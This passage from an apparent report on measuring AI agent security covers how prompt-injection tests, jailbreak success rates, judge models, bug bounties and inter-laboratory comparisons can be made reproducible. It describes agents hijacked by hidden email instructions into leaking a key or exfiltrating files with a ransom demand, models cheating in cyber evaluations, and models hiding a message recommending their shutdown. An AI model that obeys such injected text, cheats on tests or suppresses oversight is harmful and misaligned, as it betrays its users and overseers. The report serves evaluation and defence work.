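The margin seems too strict for hash seeds. The sandwich defence lowered Qwen3-32B's rate by 18.5 and 16.0 points but still failed, because the margin was 21.0 points. Yet changing the seed had moved the undefended rate by no more than 1.8 points. The worst case is more realistic for a choice such as sorting. Of the 93 verdicts that changed when the researchers sorted Llama-3.1-8B's tools, 84 changed in the attacker's favour. A developer who wanted a good score could also pick a favourable seed or order.

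### Detecting a small effect

To find smaller effects, Bounite and Iklassov replaced the Python set with a shuffle that depends on a key, a long random number that the tester draws. Each case gets its own tool order, which anyone with the key can recreate. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed no longer changed any of the seven models' verdicts. Changing the key still changed about as many verdicts as changing the seed had, so the tester has to average results over several keys.

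They then fixed their analysis in advance and ran Llama-3.1-8B with and without the sandwich defence under the same eight new keys. The attack success rate was lower with the defence under every key, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence did nothing, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of all eight having the same sign would be $2/2^8$, or 0.8%. The researchers doubled this to 1.6% because they tested two models. The sandwich defence therefore appears to help this model a little, which neither single-seed comparison could establish.

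A run of all 400 cases took between 0.5 and 2.4 hours of GPU time, so 16 runs took between 8 and 38 hours. A small laboratory can afford this with an 8-billion-parameter model, but it could be expensive with a large hosted one.

### What an attributed effect leaves open

An effect may pass TARE's test without improving security. With the warning in place, the share of cases in which Mistral-Nemo-12B called any tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. Of the 110 attacks that the warning stopped, 76 ended without a single tool call. An email assistant that no longer opens emails can't leak a key, but it isn't doing its job. Bounite and Iklassov therefore recommend reporting how often the agent acts, and how often attacks succeed when it does. The warning did help Mistral-Nemo-12B by the second measure, as the attack success rate among cases with a tool call fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. It also had drawbacks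 on other models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose success rate on its legitimate tasks fell from 50.5% to 17.0%.

The method covers only the conditions a tester thinks to vary. It would miss a sorting step inside other software, and testing two hash seeds gives only a lower bound on the effect that hash seeds can have. The results also hold only for one running copy of the server. Two copies started with identical settings differed on up to 116 of 397 verdicts, probably because of rounding.

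Hosted models are the hardest case for an outside laboratory. Exact repeats changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the hash seed from the services' own variation. TARE cannot stop a dishonest evaluator from hiding unfavourable runs. Evaluators can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their keys before they start so that others can check their choices, but the researchers had not done this.

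### Runs that measured nothing

Agent Security Bench has only two verdicts, so it counts a crashed run as a failed attack. Bounite and Iklassov discovered this partly by accident. The benchmark's software begins each conversation with two system messages, which the message formats of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B don't allow. In four runs, the server rejected all 400 requests, so the models never received an attack. The benchmark still reported an attack success rate of 0%, the most secure-looking result in the study.

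Partial failures are harder to spot. Mistral-Nemo-12B's attack success rate was 30.0% with defensive markers around the task and 30.5% without them, but the server had rejected 71 of the 400 cases. On the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs of the comparison, the rate was 35.6% with the markers and 30.3% without them. The markers may therefore have made the model more vulnerable, although the difference was too small to pass TARE's test.

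TARE gives such runs a third verdict, "inconclusive", and reports their share next to the attack success rate. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, uses the same label when the agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning. Under the study's rule, a run of the email test would be inconclusive if the assistant didn't open the malicious email. Counting that run as a success for the defence would reflect whether the assistant opened the email, rather than whether it resisted the attack. TARE, however, counts a case as a failed attack if the agent was running normally and didn't act. Laboratories have to agree on which rule to use before they compare rates.

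Recorded successes can also be false, in that the model did not solve the task as intended. In July 2026, AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Errors by judge models

Judge models' decisions can also depend on the test set-up. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven judges 98 actions proposed by customer-service agents, along with the company's policy and the conversation so far. The judges had to allow each action, block it or refer it to the user. Reordering the same evidence changed the decisions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the steadiest judge, on 7% of the actions, and those of the other six on 17% to 91%. Repeating the test with identical inputs changed decisions on at most 4 of 97 actions.

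For the three steadiest judges, every change was between allowing an action and blocking it. Someone who wants a harmful action approved could therefore look for an order that gets it approved. To address this, the researchers showed a judge three shuffled versions and accepted a decision only if it was the same for all three. Contradictory decisions about the same action fell from 3–47%, depending on the judge, to 0–2%, but the judges reached no decision on 5–65% of the actions. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it measured only whether the judges were consistent.

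*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judge models with people. The researchers attacked four open models and used one judge model to pick out the answers that looked harmful. They and hired raters then labelled 6,642 of those answers. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups.) Four other judge models, tested on a balanced subset, were on average slightly better than chance.

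The coin-flip result applies to attacks that generate many answers and keep the one a judge rates most harmful, but not to all answers. One judge had already rated every answer in the set harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the set leaves out the plain refusals that judges usually classify correctly. Best-of-N, one of the attacks tested, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Over that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly record a success against a model that never gave a harmful answer.

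The researchers suggest multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If a judge flags the answers to 40 of 100 attacks and people confirm that 10 of those are harmful, the corrected rate is 10%. If the judge also missed five harmful answers among the other 60, the true rate is 15%. The study had no labels for unflagged answers, so its correction removes false successes without adding back the missed ones. A laboratory should have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers for each kind of attack, because precision measured on one kind may not hold for another.

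A badly chosen test case can give a misleading result even if the judge makes no mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises an earlier study that reported success rates above 80% for attacks involving political activities. It argues that many of the requests weren't harmful, so a model that answered them had done nothing wrong. The planted key avoids both judging errors and badly chosen test cases.

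### Agents over repeated runs

Agents take many steps, so they have more opportunities to diverge than a model that answers a single question. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They set the temperature to zero where they could, although reasoning models don't offer that setting. They measured outcome consistency as

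$C = \dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_t (2\hat p_t-1)^2$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Applied to leaks, the email that works in 8% of runs would score $(0.16-1)^2$, or 0.71. An assistant that leaked every time would score a perfect 1, so a tester should never report consistency without the leak rate. Five runs also flatter an erratic agent, because a task with an exactly even chance of success would score 0.2 on average.

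Consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order may matter in security, because an assistant that reads a hostile email before checking its instructions may behave differently from one that checks them first. The study used no attacks, so this is only a plausible guess.

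Rabanser and colleagues also found that many models were sensitive to rewording, although most coped well with faulty tools. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with 150 tool-calling tasks on three hosted models. Across ten reruns at temperature zero, between one and four tasks per model switched between passing and failing. Harmless rewording, such as putting neutral labels around the request, barely changed the averages but changed which tasks passed.

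Chen and colleagues report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. This exaggerates the difference, because their figure for rewording is the scatter of individual verdicts, while their figure for reruns is the scatter of a 150-task average. Such an average varies about 12 times less than a single result ($\sqrt{150} \approx 12$). Compared on the same basis, the ratios range from roughly 1 to 5, and for one of the models rewording caused no more variation than rerunning. Rewording is still worth testing, but the size of its effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

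### Memory, time and tokens

The computer an agent runs on can also change the result. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processing power limits. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of runs to fail under the strictest limits and 0.5% without limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest ones.

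Up to about three times the recommended resources, extra capacity mainly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on the score. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before, for example by installing large software packages, so the resource limit had become part of what the test measured. Anthropic advises testers to record both the guaranteed resources and the level at which the system stops a run, and to be sceptical of leads under 3 points if the set-ups aren't documented and matched. Terminal-Bench has since used this method to set the limits in version 4.0.

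Faulty tasks can matter more than hardware. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged. Task defects may therefore make individual scores wrong without changing the ranking much.

Token budgets have the largest effects. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on cyber tasks, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.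 A laboratory that tested only at the lower budget could therefore get perfectly reproducible results that badly underestimate the model's ability to carry out attacks.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Raising the token budget above its usual level added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but only 0.3 on a medical benchmark. Because the gain varies by benchmark, a laboratory has to check whether the score is still rising at the token limit it uses.

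They also let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. Scoring only the first or last answer gave lower results on most benchmarks. In a security test, the right choice depends on whether the attacker can tell if an attempt worked. Someone who asks the email assistant to send them a key finds out at once, while someone who tries to corrupt a hidden file may never know.

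### Varying many conditions at once

TARE varies details that shouldn't matter. A tester also needs to know about conditions that might reasonably change an agent's behaviour, such as its instructions or the presence of human oversight. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 such factors independently in 11 simulated environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They preregistered their research questions and analysis.

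The environments included a company email assistant, a spam filter and a security analyst. In each one, the model could act in a way its users hadn't approved, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down. Judge models checked for one specific behaviour in each environment, using descriptions that the researchers had written and refined until misclassifications were rare.

Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the AI's goals. They included a conflict between the AI's goals and people's, a threat to replace the AI, and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, irrelevant filler text and the date. For each run the software chose the factors' values at random, and the researchers fitted

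$\log\dfrac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12})$

where $p$ is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, $b$ is a baseline for the model and environment, and $c_i$ is the effect of factor $F_i$. An effect of $\log 2$ doubles the odds. It would raise an 8% leak rate to about 15%, and a 50% rate to 67%.

To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much each improved the fit. If the strategic factors alone improve it by $A$, the others alone by $B$, and all 12 together by $C$, the strategic share is

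$\dfrac{A-B+C}{2C}$

The strategic share is the average of the share that the strategic factors explain when added first, $A/C$, and when added last, $(C-B)/C$. It was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most models. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable, though the more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect, which is some evidence that models were not carefully pursuing an outcome.

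Stated goals and goal conflicts had the most consistent effects, and 92% of their clear effects were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. But a consistent effect doesn't show why a model acted as it did. In one environment, a user asked the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often held the email back and asked the user for clarification, which may have been a sensible response to a tense situation.

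Early versions of the environments typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. This creates a problem that affects most attack tests. If a tester adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour, the fall may have nothing to do with the threat itself, because the tester had selected a scenario that happened to work with it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each change on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

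That makes comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the absolute rates still come from environments built to provoke misbehaviour. AISI acknowledges that it is unclear how often such behaviour occurs outside the test. Some models' outputs also included statements that they were being tested, which makes it harder to apply the results to ordinary use.

A security laboratory could use the design with little extra effort. If it randomly varies the sender, the date and the tool order in 2,000 runs of the email test, every run contributes to the estimate of each effect. Testing the conditions one at a time would need a separate set of runs for each.

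### The minimum record

A second laboratory can repeat a test only if the first has recorded how it ran. To attribute the verdict to the assistant, the attack or a defence, it also needs comparison runs in which the other conditions changed. For the email assistant, the minimum record would be:

| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour, the set of emails it covers, and the conditions the claim ignores, such as tool order |
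| System | Version, instructions, date, tools, filters, temperature, and provider or server |
| Harness | Exact code, hash seed, sampling seeds, and the rule or key that orders the tools |
| Limits | Memory, processing power, time, tokens, number of attempts, and any feedback to the attacker |
| Scoring | Rule for a leak, treatment of failed runs, and any judge's version, prompt and human-checked errors |
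| Results | Transcript and verdict for every run, number of inconclusive runs, how often the assistant acted, and its success on normal tasks |
| Comparisons | An exact repeat, a repeat with a different tool order, and a run of the same email without the hidden request |

The harness can log most of this automatically. The comparisons take more work, but a laboratory needs them to conclude that the hidden request caused the leak. If the assistant also sends out the key when the request is absent, the laboratory has found a different fault. To test a defence, the laboratory should run the assistant with and without the defence under the same set of tool orders, using at least eight orders if it expects a small effect.

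An outsider testing a hosted assistant can't fill in every row and should mark the missing details as unknown. Alternating defended and undefended runs over the same hours would help, because a change on the provider's server would then affect both about equally.

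## Attack tests and the reproduction of a security finding

A second laboratory with a full record can repeat an attack test, but it still won't know whether the first laboratory tried the right attacks. The questions in a performance test stay the same however the system answers, but an attacker reads the replies, rewrites whatever nearly worked and tries again. The system's average result on typical inputs is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to the inputs an attacker eventually uses.

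In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an AI agent running on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated workplaces in which attackers use hostile text to try to hijack an agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. A careful second laboratory could probably have reproduced either figure, but the 11% badly understated the risk from a determined attacker.

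### Three kinds of security claim

A laboratory may claim that an attack can work, that it works at a certain rate, or that nobody found a working attack within a stated budget. Disputes often arise because one side makes one of these claims and the other asks for evidence of a different one.

A laboratory needs only one success to show that an attack can work, as long as it can prove the success happened, for example with the planted key and a complete transcript. A failed rerun doesn't refute the claim. Identical output is the most useful grade of reproducibility here, but if the host doesn't allow exact replay, a second party can still examine the records and reach an identical verdict on the original run.

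A claim about how often attacks succeed needs a defined set of attacks, a rule for counting successes and a stopping rule chosen in advance. Reproduction should be judged by whether a second tester finds the same rate, so a developer who saw no leaks in ten runs has to run more tests before disputing a laboratory's reported leak rate of 8%.

Whether testers find an attack depends on the search as well as the system, so the laboratory should state who searched, for how long, how many attempts they made and what they could see, including whether they got feedback. It also helps to have the same team attack an assistant with a known weakness, using the same budget. If they can't break that one either, their failure against the first assistant is little evidence that it is secure.

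The upper bound for a series of clean runs applies only to attacks from the same source, so it excludes attacks that nobody on the team thought of. One way to account for these is to treat each team's whole search as a single trial. By the earlier formula, one clean search is compatible with a chance of up to 95% that another team of similar skill would succeed, even if the first team sent thousands of emails. Five independent teams that all found nothing would lower the bound to 45%, and ten would lower it to 26%. None of the three grades fits this claim exactly, because a second team would send different emails and would be trying to reproduce the conclusion that a search of this size finds nothing.

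### What a success rate counts

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. Its example is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Adding patients would not make those rates comparable. The quantity that an attack success rate estimates depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker has, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts.

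One example is a study of jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established one. The 31% came from one final answer per harmful request. For the 89%, the model generated eight answers per request under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. The new method may still be better, but these two figures don't show that it is.

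The Microsoft researchers then ran 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 models, with 49 answers per request under each setting. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because the successes were spread over more requests. Extra attempts help only when a request succeeds some of the time but not always.

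Repeating the same request was a strong attack. The researchers took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreak methods and submitted each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B at temperature 2, without any jailbreak. They counted 83% of the requests as successes. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%.

The two studies used different judges, and some of the 83% may come from judging errors, which add up over 50 attempts. But the same problem affects the jailbreak figures, so it is reasonable to require a new method to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts and the same judge.

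The choice of goals can also distort a comparison. The 160 requests included the political ones mentioned earlier, and the researchers considered only one out of ten of those a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Another request only asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

Even with the same goals and number of attempts, a judge can make two equally secure systems look different. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

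$\mathrm{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$

In the researchers' example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but it reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. This can happen in practice. In an earlier study, the judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Laboratories should therefore check a judge's errors separately for each system, as well as for each kind of attack.

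### Twenty-five attempts

Counting repeated attempts is legitimate when a real attacker could repeat an attack without being noticed. CAISI gave the Claude agent five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25.

The attack success rate was 80% after 25 attempts, so all 25 attempts must have failed in about a fifth of the cases. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate would have been almost 100%. The agent was reliably secure in some situations and unreliable in others, which neither average shows. A laboratory could show this by publishing the rate after one, five and 25 attempts, along with the results for each case.

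The five tasks also differed greatly in the harm they could cause. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to a stranger. In the most serious, the agent had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason, and an attack that rarely works can still be the most important result in a report.

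### A contest with 271,588 attempts

Some of the largest recent tests are public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 simulated scenarios. An indirect prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as an email. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

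CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. The success rates are harder to interpret. They ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't show how secure current models are.

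The overall attack success rate depends on whether the denominator is attempts or submissions. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

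The paper describes its results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because the rates include failed drafts by inexperienced participants and exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user. A skilled attacker who didn't care about being noticed might succeed more often.

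For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The participants showed no sign of running out of successful attacks when the contest ended, so a longer contest would probably have found more. It might not have found many new weaknesses, though, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted two versions of an attack that differed by one word as two successes.

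The comparison is fairer because the organisers hid the models' names and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. However, a few skilled participants still had a large influence on the results, and they could reuse a successful idea on other models. The attempts are therefore far from independent, so error bars that treat them as 271,588 separate trials would be much too narrow. A second contest with new participants would probably still find a large gap between the models at 0.5% and 8.5%, but it might well change the order of models with similar rates.

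### How bounty programmes check a finding

Companies that pay outsiders for security reports have to decide which findings are real. Google explained in 2024 that this is difficult for AI because staff who can't reproduce a report don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the fault appears about once in a hundred tries. They would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once. In the first year of its generative AI bounty, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led to a fix or other mitigation. The share is similar across its other bounties, which suggests that the process works reasonably well, although it doesn't show how many real faults the staff missed.

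Several programmes require a finding to be reproducible but don't set a minimum rate. Under its May 2026 security policy, Anthropic requires a working demonstration and pays nothing for a report that isn't detailed enough to reproduce the problem. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires the fault to be reproducible on the latest fully patched version. Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which could be especially useful for a rare fault if it lets staff find the original exchange in their records.

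Requiring the latest version directs money towards faults that still matter, but a real finding can fail to reproduce if the operator updates the system before anyone checks it. Mozilla's AI bounty programme, 0DIN, has a similar rule and aims to validate reports within two weeks, during which a hosted model could change. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, guidance from a company that runs bounty programmes, advises organisations to freeze non-critical updates while researchers are testing. If an urgent patch is unavoidable, the organisation should announce it with a time and version number.

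"Reproducible" can also mean something other than it does in metrology. In 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, an attack that works on a standard copy of one model can earn $500, while one that works on models from different providers can earn $2,500. Success on a second company's model shows that the weakness is more widespread, which is a good reason to pay more, but it doesn't reproduce the original measurement because the thing measured has changed.

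Other programmes set a fixed challenge. The top prize in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one jailbreak prompt that got answers to all five safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each question, it succeeds on all five in $0.8^5$, or 33%, of attempts. With ten attempts at the full set, the chance of succeeding on all five at least once is 98%. A rule like this is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the number of attempts.

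Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also uses a fixed set of questions, but pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Participants test a free copy that matches the model and safeguards in live use. This largely solves the problem of identifying the system, at least for Anthropic and the participant. But participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish the questions or their jailbreaks without permission, so an outside laboratory can't easily repeat the test.

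### Five successes in ten

The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in March requires a hijack to work at least half the time, but the announcement doesn't specify how many times to try it. Suppose a reviewer makes ten independent attempts and accepts the report if at least five succeed. For a flaw with a true rate of 30%, the chance of passing is

$\displaystyle\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.15$

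The reviewer would reject the report about 85% of the time. But if an attacker sent the same text to ten users whose agents each had a 30% chance of being hijacked, the chance of hijacking at least one would be $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

The number of attempts makes a large difference, even if the threshold stays at half:

| True success rate | At least 1 in 2 | At least 5 in 10 | At least 10 in 20 |
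|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 51% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 70% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

More attempts separate weak flaws from strong ones more reliably, but a flaw that works exactly half the time still has about an even chance of passing. A researcher can also improve the odds of passing by repeating the whole test. A flaw that works 30% of the time has a 62% chance of passing at least once in six separate batches of ten attempts. A recording of the successful batch would look convincing, which is why Bounite and Iklassov treat an evaluator's choice of which run to report as a threat to the result. The reviewer should either run the attempts or ask for the log of every attempt.

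When the evidence is objective, a high threshold does little to keep out false reports and mostly screens out real but less reliable flaws. If the agent never leaks the planted key, the report fails whether the rule requires one success in ten runs or five. A high threshold is more defensible when a judge model scores the result. If the judge wrongly reports a success in 5% of runs, a nonexistent flaw would pass the one-in-ten rule about 40% of the time, but almost never pass the five-in-ten rule.

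OpenAI may also have practical reasons for the 50% rule, since a reliable attack is easier to investigate and probably affects more users. It could serve those aims by accepting any verified success and basing the payment on the success rate. Its separate security bounty already does something similar. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, writes that high-quality reports can now earn a multiple of the base reward, and that OpenAI values a reliable demonstration because it helps engineers isolate the bug.

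A standard report form would make such decisions easier to compare. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, support standardised AI flaw reports and a central place to collect them. For a system whose output varies, the form should at least include the number of attempts, the number of successes and why the researcher stopped.

### Fixed attack sets and adaptive testing

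A fixed set of attacks is the easiest kind of security test to repeat. Two laboratories can send the same 100 attack emails, and a developer can use them before and after a repair. But once the set is public, the developer can train the model on it, or the emails can end up in training data by accident. If the attacks' success rate then falls from 30% to 2%, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or the model may only have learned to recognise those emails. New emails of the same kind can help distinguish the two. If they still succeed 25% of the time, the repair hasn't achieved much.

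Fixed sets also go out of date as attackers find new methods. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. CAISI's increase from 11% to 81% suggests the same problem, although it compares attacks on one model and doesn't show how quickly a fixed set loses its value.

The way organisers select an attack set also affects what it can measure. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen but had not worked on any of the contest's closed models. This selection limits the harm from publishing the attacks, but it also makes the set almost useless for testing those closed models. If a tester ran the set on one of them and found a success rate near 0%, the result would reflect how the attacks were selected rather than how secure the model is.

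They also built a larger benchmark of 2,679 attacks, which they run for others on request. It contains up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Each attack has worked on its original target, but some may have succeeded by chance. If an attack works 20% of the time and is added to the set after one success, it will probably fail the next time even if the developer has changed nothing. A laboratory should therefore rerun the whole set on the old version before attributing a lower success rate to a repair.

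CAISI reported that attacks developed against the more secure models were particularly likely to work on the less secure ones, but the reverse wasn't true. Attacks collected from an easy target can therefore make a stronger model look safer than it is. A laboratory that can run only one round of adaptive testing would do better to collect attacks on the most resistant system it can use, then try them on the others.

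Adaptive testing is closer to what a real attacker does, but nobody can repeat it exactly, because the same attackers have learned from the first round and a new team brings different skills. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their results every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. This keeps the test current, but a change in the success rate could come from the models, the scenarios or the participants. Including the same frozen, openly available model in every round would help separate the effect of new models from the other two. If the success rate against that model rose from 8% to 12%, then, apart from chance variation, the participants must have become more effective or the scenarios easier to attack, and the organisers could interpret the other models' rates accordingly.

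CAISI's method combines the two approaches. Its team adapted the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others. A second laboratory couldn't repeat the creative search, but it could repeat the measurement if it had the finished attacks, the held-out tasks and the same version of the model. The attacks are specific to the model they were written for, so the laboratory would need a new search after a major update to the model.

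Keeping a fixed set of attacks private slows its decline, but the provider of a hosted system receives every attack the laboratory sends and may be able to log it. The set may therefore stop being private the first time the laboratory uses it, unless the provider agrees not to train on its logs or supplies a copy of the system that the laboratory can run itself.

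## The same system tested by different laboratories

When only one laboratory tests a system, readers can't tell how much the results depend on that laboratory's software, prompts and habits. The direct test of reproducibility is to have several laboratories measure the same system and compare their results. AI institutes have begun to work together on testing, but they have mostly pooled their effort and rarely compared independent results.

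### How other fields compare laboratories

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether laboratories agree on the amount of lead in soil. An organiser mixes a large batch of soil, checks that portions are alike and stay stable in storage, and sends one to each laboratory with written instructions. Each laboratory measures its portion without seeing the others' results and reports a value and its uncertainty. The organiser analyses the spread, either to estimate the method's between-laboratory variance or to find laboratories with outlying results.

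For two results $x_1$ and $x_2$ with standard errors $u_1$ and $u_2$, a simple check is

$\zeta = \dfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}$

Chance alone rarely produces a $\zeta$ above 2 or below −2. A value outside that range suggests that someone made a mistake or understated their uncertainty, or that the laboratories measured different things.

For the email assistant, the organiser would send each laboratory a frozen copy of the whole system, the planted key, the attack emails and the rule for counting leaks. Chemists often include a sample with a known amount of the substance being measured. The equivalent here would be a dummy assistant programmed to leak in 20% of runs. If a laboratory reported 12% after 1,000 runs, its harness would almost certainly be at fault.

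### Three institutes and one model

In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran a pilot that came close to this design. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, on public benchmarks, none of which concerned security. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore initially got 89.9% and the US 96.4%, even though all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

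The institutes shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The UK's score was 94.8%, with a stated margin of 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the US. If those margins are standard errors, $\zeta$ is about 2, which is borderline. But the margins mostly reflect uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions, and both institutes used the same ones. The gap is about 21 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and probably comes from the set-up. The US and Singapore used the same worked examples, while the UK apparently used different ones.

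The original 89.9% is a better guide to reproducibility than the corrected figure. The correction shows that the institutes could find the cause of the discrepancy once they compared their work. A laboratory working alone would probably have published 89.9%, with an error bar far too small to include 96.4%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the gap came from differences in how the institutes prompted the model, not from mistakes. The UK gave the model basic instructions and got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 73.3%. Singapore also gave basic instructions but added four examples, and got 77.5%. The US let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and got 82.7%.

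The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins that the UK and US reported. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three results, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be half or six times as large. Still, more questions would not have brought the scores together, because the institutes had left the prompt out of the measurand. They discussed registering their plans in advance, which would at least reveal such differences before testing.

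### The agent exercise of July 2025

The Network's second exercise, in February 2025, covered testing across languages, and its third covered agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the third exercise's results to 17 July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The nine participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

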